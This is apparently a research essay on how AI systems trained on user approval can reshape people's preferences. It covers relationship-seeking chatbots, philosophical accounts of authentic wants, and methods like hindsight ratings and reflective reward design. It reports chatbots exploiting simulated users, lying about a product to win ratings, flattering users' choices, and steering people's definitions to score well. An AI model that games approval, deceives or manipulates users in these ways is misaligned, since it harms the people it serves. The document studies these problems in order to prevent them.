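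The researchers adjusted how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a list of numbers, from its internal activity. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have personal experiences, and at the other it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. After each session, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. To measure wanting, the researchers asked them each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended.

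In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and warmed to the others. A company that relied on first-session ratings would still have picked the more engaging kind, but it would have overestimated the long-term advantage. If the gap kept closing at the same rate, about 0.36 points per session, it would disappear after another 11 sessions, but the experiment didn't run long enough to test this.

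Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster among users of relationship-seeking chatbots. These users' interest in seeking AI companionship in future also rose, by about 6 points compared with users of relationship-avoiding chatbots. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the type of chatbot made no significant difference to this interest a month later. This suggests that repeated chatbot use can change what people want from AI in ways a single conversation may not reveal.

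The new wants came with no measurable benefit to well-being. Relationship-seeking chatbots put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but after a month they had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues therefore doubt that this pattern resembles human friendship, in which the initial excitement fades but the relationship deepens.

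Both liking and wanting the chatbot rose for 45% of participants, while 23% came to want it more but like it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependency. Relationship-seeking chatbots produced about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 users, compared with relationship-avoiding ones. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can reasonably feel sad about losing something they valued.

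The effects were strongest when the model was moderately relationship-seeking, at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and people reacted against the most relationship-seeking version. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, fairly close to 0.5.

Kirk and colleagues chose the chatbots' settings in advance and did not train them on participants' ratings. Their results show that a quality people initially approve of can increase their later demand for it. Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot trained on approval can find ways to exploit users, but those users were simulated. Neither team observed a chatbot learning from real people's approval to change what those people wanted.

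### Feedback between users and models

A model can also learn from people whose views earlier models have influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines whether this feedback loop could leave a whole population confident in false beliefs. In its mathematical model, this lock-in depends on the feedback loop and on people trusting the AI system too much.

An example with invented numbers shows how these could work together. Suppose a group thinks a claim has a 60% chance of being true, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A chatbot learns this view from them and repeats it. If they treat its answer as independent evidence, they multiply their odds by 1.5, giving 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The developers then retrain the chatbot on the group's more confident views. After two more rounds of the same mistake, the group is 96% confident, although nobody has learned anything new about the claim.

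The researchers also ran simulations in which this kind of loop reduced the variety of people's beliefs and values. They looked for a similar effect in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that users' conversations covered a narrower range of concepts after the release of new model versions. They describe this as partial support for the hypothesis. Conversations can become less varied without people's values becoming more alike, for example if users settle on fewer kinds of tasks or a new release attracts different users.

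## What could make a preference a person's own

Friends, jobs and books change what people want, as AI systems do, and hardly anyone would say that a taste someone picked up from a friend is not their own. To object to the changes that AI systems cause, we need some account of which wants are a person's own.

In an invented case, Nora has four close friends, sees them most weeks and thinks of herself as someone who keeps in touch. She starts using an AI assistant that remembers everything she tells it and is always available. She cancels a dinner, then several more. After a year she no longer wants the friendships, and she is content. The assistant never lied to her, and nobody at the company planned the change.

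This may already be happening. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites reports from users of the companion chatbot Replika who could no longer go for a walk without it or used it instead of seeing people. These reports don't show whether the chatbot made people withdraw or they were already withdrawn when they started using it. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on social connection after a month.

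Buijsman and colleagues describe two conditions for autonomy, the ability to govern oneself. Competence covers abilities such as planning and self-control, and authenticity requires that the values guiding a person are truly hers. Some losses of competence are harmless. A programmer who can no longer code unaided may still achieve more with an AI assistant than she did before. Buijsman and colleagues consider losing control over one's values much more serious. Nora may be running her life as competently as ever, so the doubt in her case is about authenticity.

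### Endorsing one's own wants

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known test in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He argued that what matters is a person's meta-preferences, particularly which desire she wants to act on. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, but takes the drug anyway because of a craving he rejects. The other has the same craving but is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it faded. Neither man could resist his craving, but the willing addict's craving is his own in a way that the unwilling addict's is not.

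The late-night viewer could be like either addict. The wish to sleep is her own if, at half past twelve, she wishes she could resist the next video, while the wish to keep watching is her own if she would defend staying up late against anyone who tried to stop her.

If a want becomes a person's own because she wants to have it, we can ask what makes that further want her own. Suppose a woman wants to be more ambitious only because her father mocked people who were not. A higher want could settle whether she endorses this one, but the same question would arise about that want, which leads to a regress. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a want gains no special authority just by being about another want.

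Frankfurt replied that a person can reasonably stop. Someone who adds up a column of figures and checks the result could go on checking forever, but once she is confident of the answer, she has no reason to. He later described endorsement as a kind of satisfaction, in which the person has no active interest in changing how she is. This ends the regress, but it doesn't guarantee that she stopped at a good point, because a person may be satisfied after years of thought or because she has never considered the matter.

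Manipulation is a harder problem. If a sect makes a recruit want to obey and also makes him glad that he wants to, he passes the test. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system turns a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He also passes, because he then wants to keep seeing the theories.

Frankfurt held that if a person truly identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how the identification came about. Everyone's attitudes have causes outside their control, and a rule that disqualified all wants with such causes would leave nobody with wants of their own. But testing whether people endorse their wants protects them from an AI system only if the system changes those wants without changing how people judge them. Learning from approval creates an incentive to change both.

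### How the want arose

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) challenges Frankfurt's position with a thought experiment. Ann is a philosopher who became exceptionally hard-working through years of her own choices. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but also cares about other things. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, examines her new values and wholeheartedly endorses them.

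Ann and Beth now have the same attitudes to their work, so if Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not, something besides their present attitudes must matter. According to Mele, Beth's devotion is not her own because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to assess and control her mental life and left her with values that she cannot practically shed.

Beth's case becomes less clear as time passes. Suppose that over ten years she has had many chances to reconsider the implanted values, and has given up some and kept others. It would be odd to say that the ones she kept still belong to the dean. A historical test therefore has to consider both how a want arose and what happened afterward.

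In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argued that whether a desire is autonomous depends on the person's own attitude to how it developed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to that process. She must also be able to reflect without serious self-deception or anything that disables her judgement.

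Suppose one man learns that he distrusts his neighbours because his uncle lied to him about them, and he is appalled. Another learns that he loves fishing only because his grandfather took him every summer, and he doesn't mind. Only the distrust fails the test, although both attitudes came from relatives.

One counterexample is a soldier who learned courage from a cruel sergeant. She would have resisted the treatment if she could have, but she treasures the courage. Christman's later version of the test works better for her case because it is based on whether she would feel alienated from the trait itself after reflecting on how she acquired it.

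Any historical test also has to explain why parents may shape their children's values. Small children can't assess those values and never agreed to receive them. A defender of Mele can say that a small child has no developed capacities to bypass, and that a good upbringing builds those capacities. A defender of Christman can say that most adults look back on their upbringing without feeling alienated from the values it gave them.

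Neither answer deals easily with the case of a daughter whose parents teach her that obedience is the highest virtue. As an adult, she reflects on her upbringing and approves of it by the standards her parents gave her. To conclude that her obedience is not her own, we would have to show that something impairs her reflection, and her approval of obedience can't be the only evidence. We could check whether she can give a fair description of other ways of living, whether she has met people who chose them, and what would happen to her if she left. These checks help separate a strict upbringing from indoctrination, but they are matters of degree, and someone still has to decide how much is enough.

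### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to challenge the idea that a society should aim to satisfy whatever people happen to want. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him seems to do him no harm.

This can make a restriction appear justified. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fox values grapes at 10 and berries at 4, and a fence leaves him only the berries. Removing the fence would gain him 6 and have drawbacks of 3, so it is worth doing. After a year he values grapes at 0. Removing the fence would now gain him nothing, so by his own preferences it should stay, even though he eats the same berries as before.

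Elster contrasted the fox who comes to think that the grapes he can't reach are sour with people who deliberately change their own desires, such as a Stoic who trains himself to want less. The fox's preference changes without his choosing it. Elster also thought that this unchosen kind of adjustment usually makes people think less of what they can't have, while people who adjust on purpose are more likely to learn to value what they have.

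Someone's preferences might also change because she has learned something. A person who moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city may have discovered what life there offers. Elster suggested looking at what happens when the options change back. If she prefers the country again as soon as the city becomes unavailable, she is probably adapting to what is available. A preference that came from knowing both places should last longer.

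Adapting can still be reasonable. A runner who ruins her knee might take up swimming and gradually stop missing her runs. Continuing to miss them would not repair the knee, and few people would say that her love of swimming isn't her own. She doesn't need to have planned the change, either. People get over lost jobs and lost partners without deciding to, and they usually regard this as recovery.

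Elizabeth Barnes made a related point about disability in 2009. When disabled people say that their lives go well, others sometimes dismiss this as adaptation. But almost any contented person might have adapted to their circumstances, so the dismissal works only if we have a reason besides adaptation to think that disabled lives are worse.

Adaptation therefore seems a poor test of whether a preference is someone's own. It is more useful for deciding how to use the preference as evidence. We can infer little from the runner's choice of swimming about what she would do with a sound knee, or from the fox's choice of berries about what he would eat without the fence. This matters when somebody could remove the restriction, which was Gabriel's worry about learning from such choices.

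### Directing the change

Another approach, a process test, judges a change in someone's values while it is happening. Under this test, the change is legitimate to the extent that the person could direct, slow or stop it.

Suppose a man finds poetry dull but suspects that his sister hears something in it that he can't. He reads a poem every night, nearly gives up twice, and by spring he loves it. Suppose instead that a sect keeps him awake and feeds him only when he recites verses, until he loves them. The love may be the same in both cases, so whether it is his own can't depend on whether loving poetry is good. An app that fills his feed with poems until he is hooked falls in between. He could have closed it, but he never set out to like poetry, and the company ranked the feed to earn money.

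The man's original wants don't easily justify his months of reading, since he didn't yet enjoy poetry. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), argues that such a person acts rationally on a partial grasp of a value he hopes to understand better. This gives the process test an advantage over any rule that ties people to their earlier preferences. Blocking a change that someone is pursuing also takes control away from them, as an assistant would do if it kept recommending thrillers because the man used to like them.

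However, being able to turn back can't be strictly necessary. A patient may ask a clinic not to let him leave for thirty days because he knows he will want to leave. He gave up control over the process knowingly, so it would be strange to call his recovery illegitimate. Becoming a parent also changes people in ways they can't reverse and, as L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014), can't fully imagine beforehand. A defender of the test could count a knowing commitment as a form of direction, but would then have to say how much the person must know.

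Another question is whose wants direct the process. Saying that Nora could have changed course means that she could have if she had wanted to, but the process was changing what she wanted. Suppose she rates her wish to see her friends from 0 to 100 every month and would step in if it fell by more than 10 points. It starts at 90 and drops by 5 a month. If she compares each rating with the previous month's, the drop is always 5, so she never steps in, and after a year the rating is 30. If she had compared each rating with her original 90, she would have stepped in after the third month.

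She had the same power to stop throughout. To decide whether she was really in control, we have to choose whether to judge by the standard she started with or the one she was updating. Making that choice is close to asking which values were hers.

Some parts of the process test avoid this circle. Locked doors, threats and hidden settings take away a person's control regardless of what she wants. Researchers could also check whether an assistant responds equally well when a user asks to see her friends more and when she asks to see them less. If it quietly obstructs one request, it is limiting her control, and researchers can conclude this without deciding which request expresses her real values. However, an assistant that passes this check may still have changed what she would ask for.

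### Changes that nobody notices

Buijsman and colleagues add a condition about awareness. They distinguish acting against one's values from having those values change. A hiring manager committed to fairness might use a biased AI filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six. She has unwittingly acted against her values, but she still holds them and would be upset to learn about the bias. If years of using such filters gradually changed her idea of a good candidate, the loss of her original values would be harder to detect.

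They admit that philosophers agree on little about what makes a change in values authentic, but propose a plausible minimum requirement, that the person can in principle become aware of the change. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity, meaning the central commitments through which she sees the world and decides what to do.

As evidence that people miss such changes, they cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023). Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased for or against it. They wrote more posts that matched the model's bias than a control group did, and their own opinions afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it disagreed. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute (2023), people classified medical images with help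 from a biased AI system. They made more errors than people who had never had its help, and continued to do so after the researchers took the system away.

These experiments suggest that AI systems can influence people's judgments, but they don't establish that the systems change people's values. Misclassifying an image is a mistake, and an opinion about social media is partly a belief about facts. The participants also answered soon after using the AI systems. Buijsman and colleagues expect such effects to last and accumulate into changes in values, but they present this as a hypothesis.

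The results also show only that people did not notice the influence, but the proposed condition depends on whether they could have. Most participants could have understood the bias if someone had pointed it out. If noticing with help is enough, nearly every change meets the condition, but if the person has to notice without help, many ordinary changes fail it, including those that come from growing up in a particular town. The condition needs a standard in between, such as noticing after a reasonable effort, and *Autonomy by Design* doesn't specify one.

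Still, Buijsman and colleagues give good reasons to worry more about changed values than about a single manipulated act. A person tricked into a purchase can regret it, and taking the AI system away may restore her judgement. But if the system has changed her values, she may defend the new ones, and returning to the old ones would mean acting against what she now values. If a system changed the values of a large population, it would also be hard to establish which values people had held independently of it.

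Aboodi criticised Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez in a 2025 commentary. According to their reply, *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2026), he argues that inauthentic changes may be a problem when manipulation causes them but are not a problem in their own right. He also argues that concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD cultures (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Buijsman and colleagues maintain that becoming alienated from one's identity is a problem that AI designers need to account for.

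Aboodi's view of manipulation fits many everyday judgements. If Nora had lost interest in her friends after moving to a remote village, we might feel sorry for the friends, but we would probably not say that the village had wronged her. We seem to need an explanation of why we should judge an assistant differently.

Part of the answer depends on what counts as manipulation. Some philosophers require an intention to manipulate, while others, such as Klenk (2022), think carelessness can be enough. Suppose a company trains an assistant on user approval and never checks whether users are dropping their friends. If carelessness is enough, the company may be manipulating Nora, and Aboodi could object to what it does without a separate theory of authenticity. If manipulation requires intention, the company isn't manipulating her, and Aboodi does disagree with Buijsman and colleagues. Buijsman and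 colleagues then have the stronger position, because designers have a reason to prevent a harm even if nobody intends it. But they have to show that Nora is harmed, and she doesn't feel alienated from anything.

The cultural objection matters because Buijsman and colleagues are especially concerned about people outside WEIRD cultures. They cite evidence that large language models tend to express American values, which users elsewhere might absorb without noticing. If Aboodi is right, protecting those users in the name of authenticity would impose another Western value on them. One way to avoid this is to let people object in their own terms. A grandmother who thinks duty to family matters more than self-expression can object when a chatbot weakens her grandson's sense of duty, whether or not she cares about authenticity. But her objection might conflict with what her grandson now wants, and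 authenticity was supposed to help with such conflicts.

### Judging Nora's change

Nora's contentment alone doesn't settle whether her preference is her own, even under Frankfurt's test, because she could be content without having considered whether she wants to want what she does. Even if she has considered it and is glad to be free of the effort that friendship took, the tests still lead to different conclusions about whether the preference is her own.

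| Test | Is her loss of interest her own? | What a learning system would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Yes, because she is glad of it | How she regards her present wants |
| Looking back (Christman) | Only if she would not feel alienated from it after learning how it arose | How her wants changed, and her considered response to that history |
| Bypassing (Mele) | Probably, unless the assistant got round her judgement and left her unable to change back | What caused the change, and whether she can still revise her values |
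| Sour grapes (Elster) | Doubtful if she lost interest after losing the friends | Which friendships were open to her, and when |
| Direction (process test) | Doubtful, because she could have stopped but never chose this course | What she knew, whether she tried to change course and what happened when she did |
| Awareness (Buijsman and colleagues) | No, if she could not have become aware of the change | Whether she could have noticed it, and which commitments were central to her |

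Endorsement needs the least information, since it only requires asking Nora whether she is glad. Someone independent would have to ask, because the assistant may have shaped her answer, and chatbots trained on approval have a record of encouraging people to feel good about their choices.

The order of events matters for Elster's question. Suppose that in March her friends still invited her out eight times a month, and she turned down six of the invitations while telling the assistant how much she missed her friends. By September they had almost stopped inviting her, and in December she decided that friendship was overrated. This looks like sour grapes. If she had lost interest in March, when she still had all eight invitations, she would not have been adapting to restricted options. An assistant with access to her messages could find the invitations she declined, but not the ones her friends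 never sent because they expected her to refuse.

Mele's test requires knowing what caused the change. A company could randomly give some users a version of the assistant that encourages them to see friends, then compare the groups after a year. This might show that the ordinary version reduces interest in friendship on average. It would not show whether the assistant changed Nora, who might have drifted away from her friends anyway. Nor would it show whether the assistant, if it did change her, did so by giving her good reasons or by bypassing her judgement.

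To apply Christman's test, someone would have to show Nora the history of her year and see how she reacts. A summary could accurately describe her as becoming more independent or as withdrawing from people who loved her, and she might react differently to each description. If people form some preferences only when asked about them, her reaction might also be new, and so a poor guide to what she had wanted all along. Some philosophers propose asking instead what she would want with full information, but nobody can observe that hypothetical reaction.

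The process test needs evidence about events that may never have occurred. If Nora never asked the assistant to help her see more of her friends, its records can't show how it would have responded. Researchers could simulate users who make that request at different points in the year and observe how the assistant responds, but they would still have to decide whether to judge Nora's control by what she wanted in January or what she wanted in December.

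The choice of test affects what the assistant should do. Suppose Nora asked the assistant in January always to remind her of birthdays, and a friend's birthday is now coming up. If her present endorsement decides the matter, the assistant can drop the reminder once she says she no longer cares. Under Christman's test, Nora should see how her feelings changed before the assistant treats that answer as settled. Under the process test, the assistant should keep the reminder until she deliberately cancels it, because the reminder gives her a chance to change course.

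## Learning from considered judgements instead of immediate reactions

Most of these tests depend on what Nora would say if she knew more or had thought longer, which a thumbs-up at the end of a chat doesn't show. Researchers have tried to collect better evidence by asking people to judge advice after seeing what it led to, helping them think before they answer, and letting them correct what a system has inferred about them.

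### Rating advice after its consequences

A shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on sale has it, but a chatbot tells her that one does. She buys it and rates the chat highly, because she won't discover the mistake until the television arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rating at the end of a chat is partly a prediction, which the chatbot can influence.

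They distinguish two ways of valuing her decision:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s).

Here s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is how well her decision turns out in that state, and b(s) is the probability she gives that state after the chat. The probability w(s) comes from a world model, a program that predicts outcomes without seeing what the chatbot told her.

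Suppose that buying an 8K television is worth 1 to her, buying one without 8K is worth −1 and buying nothing is worth 0. If the false claim leaves her 90% sure that the television has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the lie scores better than an honest answer that leads her to buy nothing. Under a world model that gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K, the purchase is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the honest answer scores better. The 20% estimate is wrong, since the true chance is zero, but the chatbot can't increase the error by lying more persuasively. If the world model put the chance above 50%, the lie would still score better.

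Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger language model simulated the customers and the outcomes of their decisions, and rated the chatbot's service. It gave its ratings before seeing the outcome in one version of the training, and afterwards in the other. The researchers scored each shopping decision for true utility: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed the customer's requirement, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. For example, paying $500 when a $400 television would have met the requirement scores 0.8. Satisfaction rose during training in both versions, but true utility rose only when the ratings came after the outcome, and fell below zero when they came before it.

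The researchers then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
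|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two.

The researchers told participants what to want, and that requirement stayed the same. Their mathematical model also treats the customer's preferences as fixed. The experiment therefore supports using hindsight to correct false expectations, but it doesn't test what happens when a chatbot changes what someone wants. Simulating consequences is also much easier for a television than for a friendship. Liang and colleagues accept that simple simulations may miss long-term effects, and Nora's assistant would need to forecast her whole year.

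### Asking again in daily life

Another option is to wait for real consequences. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. The first request appears after a conversation on one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. The second appears when the user opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. For example, someone who asked about holiday destinations might get the second request when she opens a booking confirmation. The extension shows her the old conversation and asks whether she would now rate it differently.

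Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants gave both ratings to 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Trust showed the clearest change. Participants revised 40 of their trust ratings, 32 of them downwards, and the average fell by 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). They revised their relevance ratings more often, but a third of those revisions were upwards and the overall change was not statistically significant.

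One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, and one of them pointed out that it had been repealed. Another participant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

The study had only eight participants and tested five qualities, so the fall in trust could be due to chance. More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework. A matching email also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't tell whether people's judgement had improved, their expectations had changed or they were showing hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. The questions also affected at least one participant, who said that answering them repeatedly had made her more aware of how readily chatbots approve of what she tells them.

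### Return visits and surveys

A video platform can look for delayed evidence without asking anyone to rate a video twice. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested watching how often people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, turned this idea into a method for estimating what users value. They assume that a session can bring someone back through impulse, which fades quickly, or through lasting value, which fades slowly. A user's rate of visits at any moment is

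μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁d) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂d)].

The sum covers all her past sessions, d is the number of days since each one, and μ is her rate of visits when no past session is affecting her. A session leads directly to an average of α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through value. β₁ and β₂ set how fast each effect fades, and β₁ is larger.

If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 0.1, about 86% of the visits due to impulse come within a day of the session, compared with about 10% of those due to value. Half of the visits due to value come more than a week later. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough record of visits determines both effects. The platform can then recommend whatever has the most lasting value. In their tests with simulated users, this gave users much more benefit than maximising engagement did.

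Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies because the method assumes that people keep returning to what they value and soon tire of what merely tempts them, which can't be confirmed from their visits alone. Someone with a ten-year habit of checking an app she dislikes would appear to value it greatly, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. The method could also undervalue a video that teaches someone to repair a tap, which may be the most useful thing she watches all year but give her no reason to return.

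*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also models return visits. In the model, users come back more often if past recommendations were good enough, but they lose interest during long stretches of use. A platform using this model might therefore increase long-term engagement by suggesting a break. It would still be maximising engagement, so any improvement for users would depend on whether longer-term engagement is good for them.

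A platform can ask about value more directly by surveying a small sample of users on whether a video was worth their time. It can then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. This could catch both the habit someone regrets and the tap video. But a user's answer may depend on when the platform asks. The late-night viewer could say yes at half past twelve and no at breakfast, and the platform would have to decide which answer to learn from.

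### Reflecting with a chatbot

Instead of waiting, a system can prompt people to think before they judge. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a dialogue that helps someone work out what she means by a value such as respect:

1. She sees a few deliberately varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains whether each is respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider.
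3. She responds to these suggestions. If her view has changed, she goes back over the examples.
4. The system asks about the case it is least sure of. It would choose one that it gives a 55% chance of being respectful over one that it gives 95%.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and judges new cases on her behalf, which makes it a personal reward function.

In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples was respectful towards its neighbours. Some cared only about whether it stayed in its own orchard, while others combined as many as seven features. The personal models averaged 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for models that had people's explanations of the examples but no reflective dialogue. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the average accuracies were 65% and 53%.

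The dialogues took about 16 minutes in the first study, on respect, and 18 in the second, on car dilemmas. Participants could label a case in about 15 seconds, so 30 labels took seven or eight minutes. Simple neural networks trained on 30 of one person's labels reached 59% for respect and 79% for the car dilemmas. Plain labelling therefore took less than half as long as the dialogue for the car dilemmas and produced better predictions. The dialogue was more useful for respect, where people disagreed more about what the word meant.

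The participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. If the dialogue changed someone's idea of respect, a model given that dialogue would have an advantage in predicting their new answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing the participants' views rather than from learning the views they already had. This is plausible because several participants said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definitions. In the first study, seven of the 21 participants went back over the examples.

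### Correcting the system's inferences

People can also reflect on what a system infers about their preferences. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way to express a preference model's inferences in ordinary language. A language model lists reasons for choosing various options and condenses them into a few named features, which for films include emotional depth and the intensity of the action. After someone chooses between two films, the system shows her three things it would infer from the choice, such as that she loves emotional films.

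In one version of the method, she keeps or removes each inference. In the other, she can change its level on a five-step scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them. The system then looks for a list of feature weights, θ, that minimises

misfit to her choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The middle term discourages extreme weights. The last term pulls the weights towards θ̄, the values implied by her corrections. Suppose fitting her choices alone gives a weight of 2 for action, but she corrects it to 0. The estimate will fall between the two, and a larger μ brings it closer to her correction.

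Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. Compared with using the same number of random features, using the named features improved predictions of people's choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows how much accuracy changed when the system also used people's corrections.

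| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices. But for films, people who kept or removed the system's inferences clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, even though it did not predict their choices any better.

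Participants may have liked the summary because they had helped write it, because it described the film-goers they would like to be, or because it was right. The researchers measured accuracy by how well the system predicted people's choices. If choices don't always reflect what people want, a summary could be closer to someone's real tastes without predicting their choices any better. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

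A person can correct only what the system shows her. If an app's list of features covered topics and styles but not the time of day, the late-night viewer could tell it that she doesn't love cooking videos, but not that she loves them at seven and regrets watching them at midnight.

### Whether there is a settled preference to find

All these methods seem to assume that people have settled preferences that an immediate reaction obscures. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable people's moral judgements are by asking them which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including their number of dependants, years on the waiting list and drinking before diagnosis. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed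 three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly every difference favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the considerations were more balanced. People who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistency.

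Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers. They compared people who were unstable both in their answers and in the pattern of reasons behind them with people who were stable in both. The error rate for the unstable group was 16 percentage points higher with these personal models, and 5 points higher with a language model trained on everyone's answers.

Random inconsistency would account for some of this loss. If someone gives her usual answer to a comparison 80% of the time, even a perfect model of her will be wrong 20% of the time. But in three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more time passed after training. A constant level of inconsistency would not cause this, so some of these people were probably changing how they decided.

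It is harder to say whether a change was an improvement. The more stable participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. A system should learn from their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Their participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, so doctors or people with more at stake might choose more consistently.

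Someone may have no preference until a researcher asks for one. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) draws on evidence that equivalent ways of asking a question can produce different rankings of the same options. In the classic experiments on preference reversal, people compare a bet that offers a likely small prize with one that offers an unlikely large prize, such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 (invented figures). Many people choose the first bet but name a higher price for the second when asked what each is worth. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. A system that learned from these people's choices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one that learned from their prices.

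Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if their ranking depends on the method used to elicit them. Baruch Fischhoff raised a similar doubt in his 1991 paper "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" Even if people have no finished preference to uncover, reflection may help them turn their underlying values into specific preferences. But two equally careful reflections could then lead the same person to different conclusions, and neither would be a mistake about what she had wanted all along.

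In the kidney study, people gave their usual answer to the easiest comparisons more than nine times in ten, so they don't seem to make up everything they say they want. A value learner could ask the same question in different ways and at different times, and treat a preference as settled only where the answers agree. Where the answers differ, the way it asks will partly determine what the person ends up wanting.

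### Who guides the reflection

An AI system that helps someone reflect can therefore influence what they conclude. A chatbot could ask the late-night viewer how tired she was yesterday, which may lead her to set a limit, or whether midnight is the only time she has to herself, which may lead her to give one up. Both questions are fair, and she would experience either conclusion as her own.

The risk grows if developers train the chatbot to run these dialogues well, for example by rewarding it for how accurately the resulting model predicts the person's later answers. People with simple views are easier to predict, so the chatbot could score well by persuading people to judge respect by a single rule. This would be an influence incentive even though every participant had reflected before answering. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* used an existing language model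 that had not been trained this way, but the model's suggestions still shaped people's definitions. Researchers could measure such steering by randomly giving people different suggestions and checking whether their conclusions differ.

### Approval after a change

Hindsight helps when a person learns new facts but keeps the same standards. If the standards have changed too, a hindsight rating has the same flaw as scoring a system by someone's final preferences. After a year, Nora might give her assistant five stars, just as she might pass Frankfurt's test.

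Waiting longer can therefore give people more information to judge with, but it can also give the system more time to change their preferences. After two days, the shopper knows whether her television has 8K, and her tastes are probably the same. After a year, Nora knows far more about life with the assistant, but the assistant has also had a year to change her. BITE keeps both ratings and doesn't treat either as the correct one. This preserves the disagreement between the earlier and later person, which storing only the latest rating would lose. Someone else still has to decide between them.

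### Who supplies considered answers

A click takes a moment, but the dialogue about respect took about 16 minutes to cover one value in a simple game. Many people don't keep up this kind of effort. Of the 1,410 participants in the kidney study, 132 completed all five sessions and passed every attention check. In the BITE study, where participants could earn up to $100, fewer than half of the conversations received a second rating.

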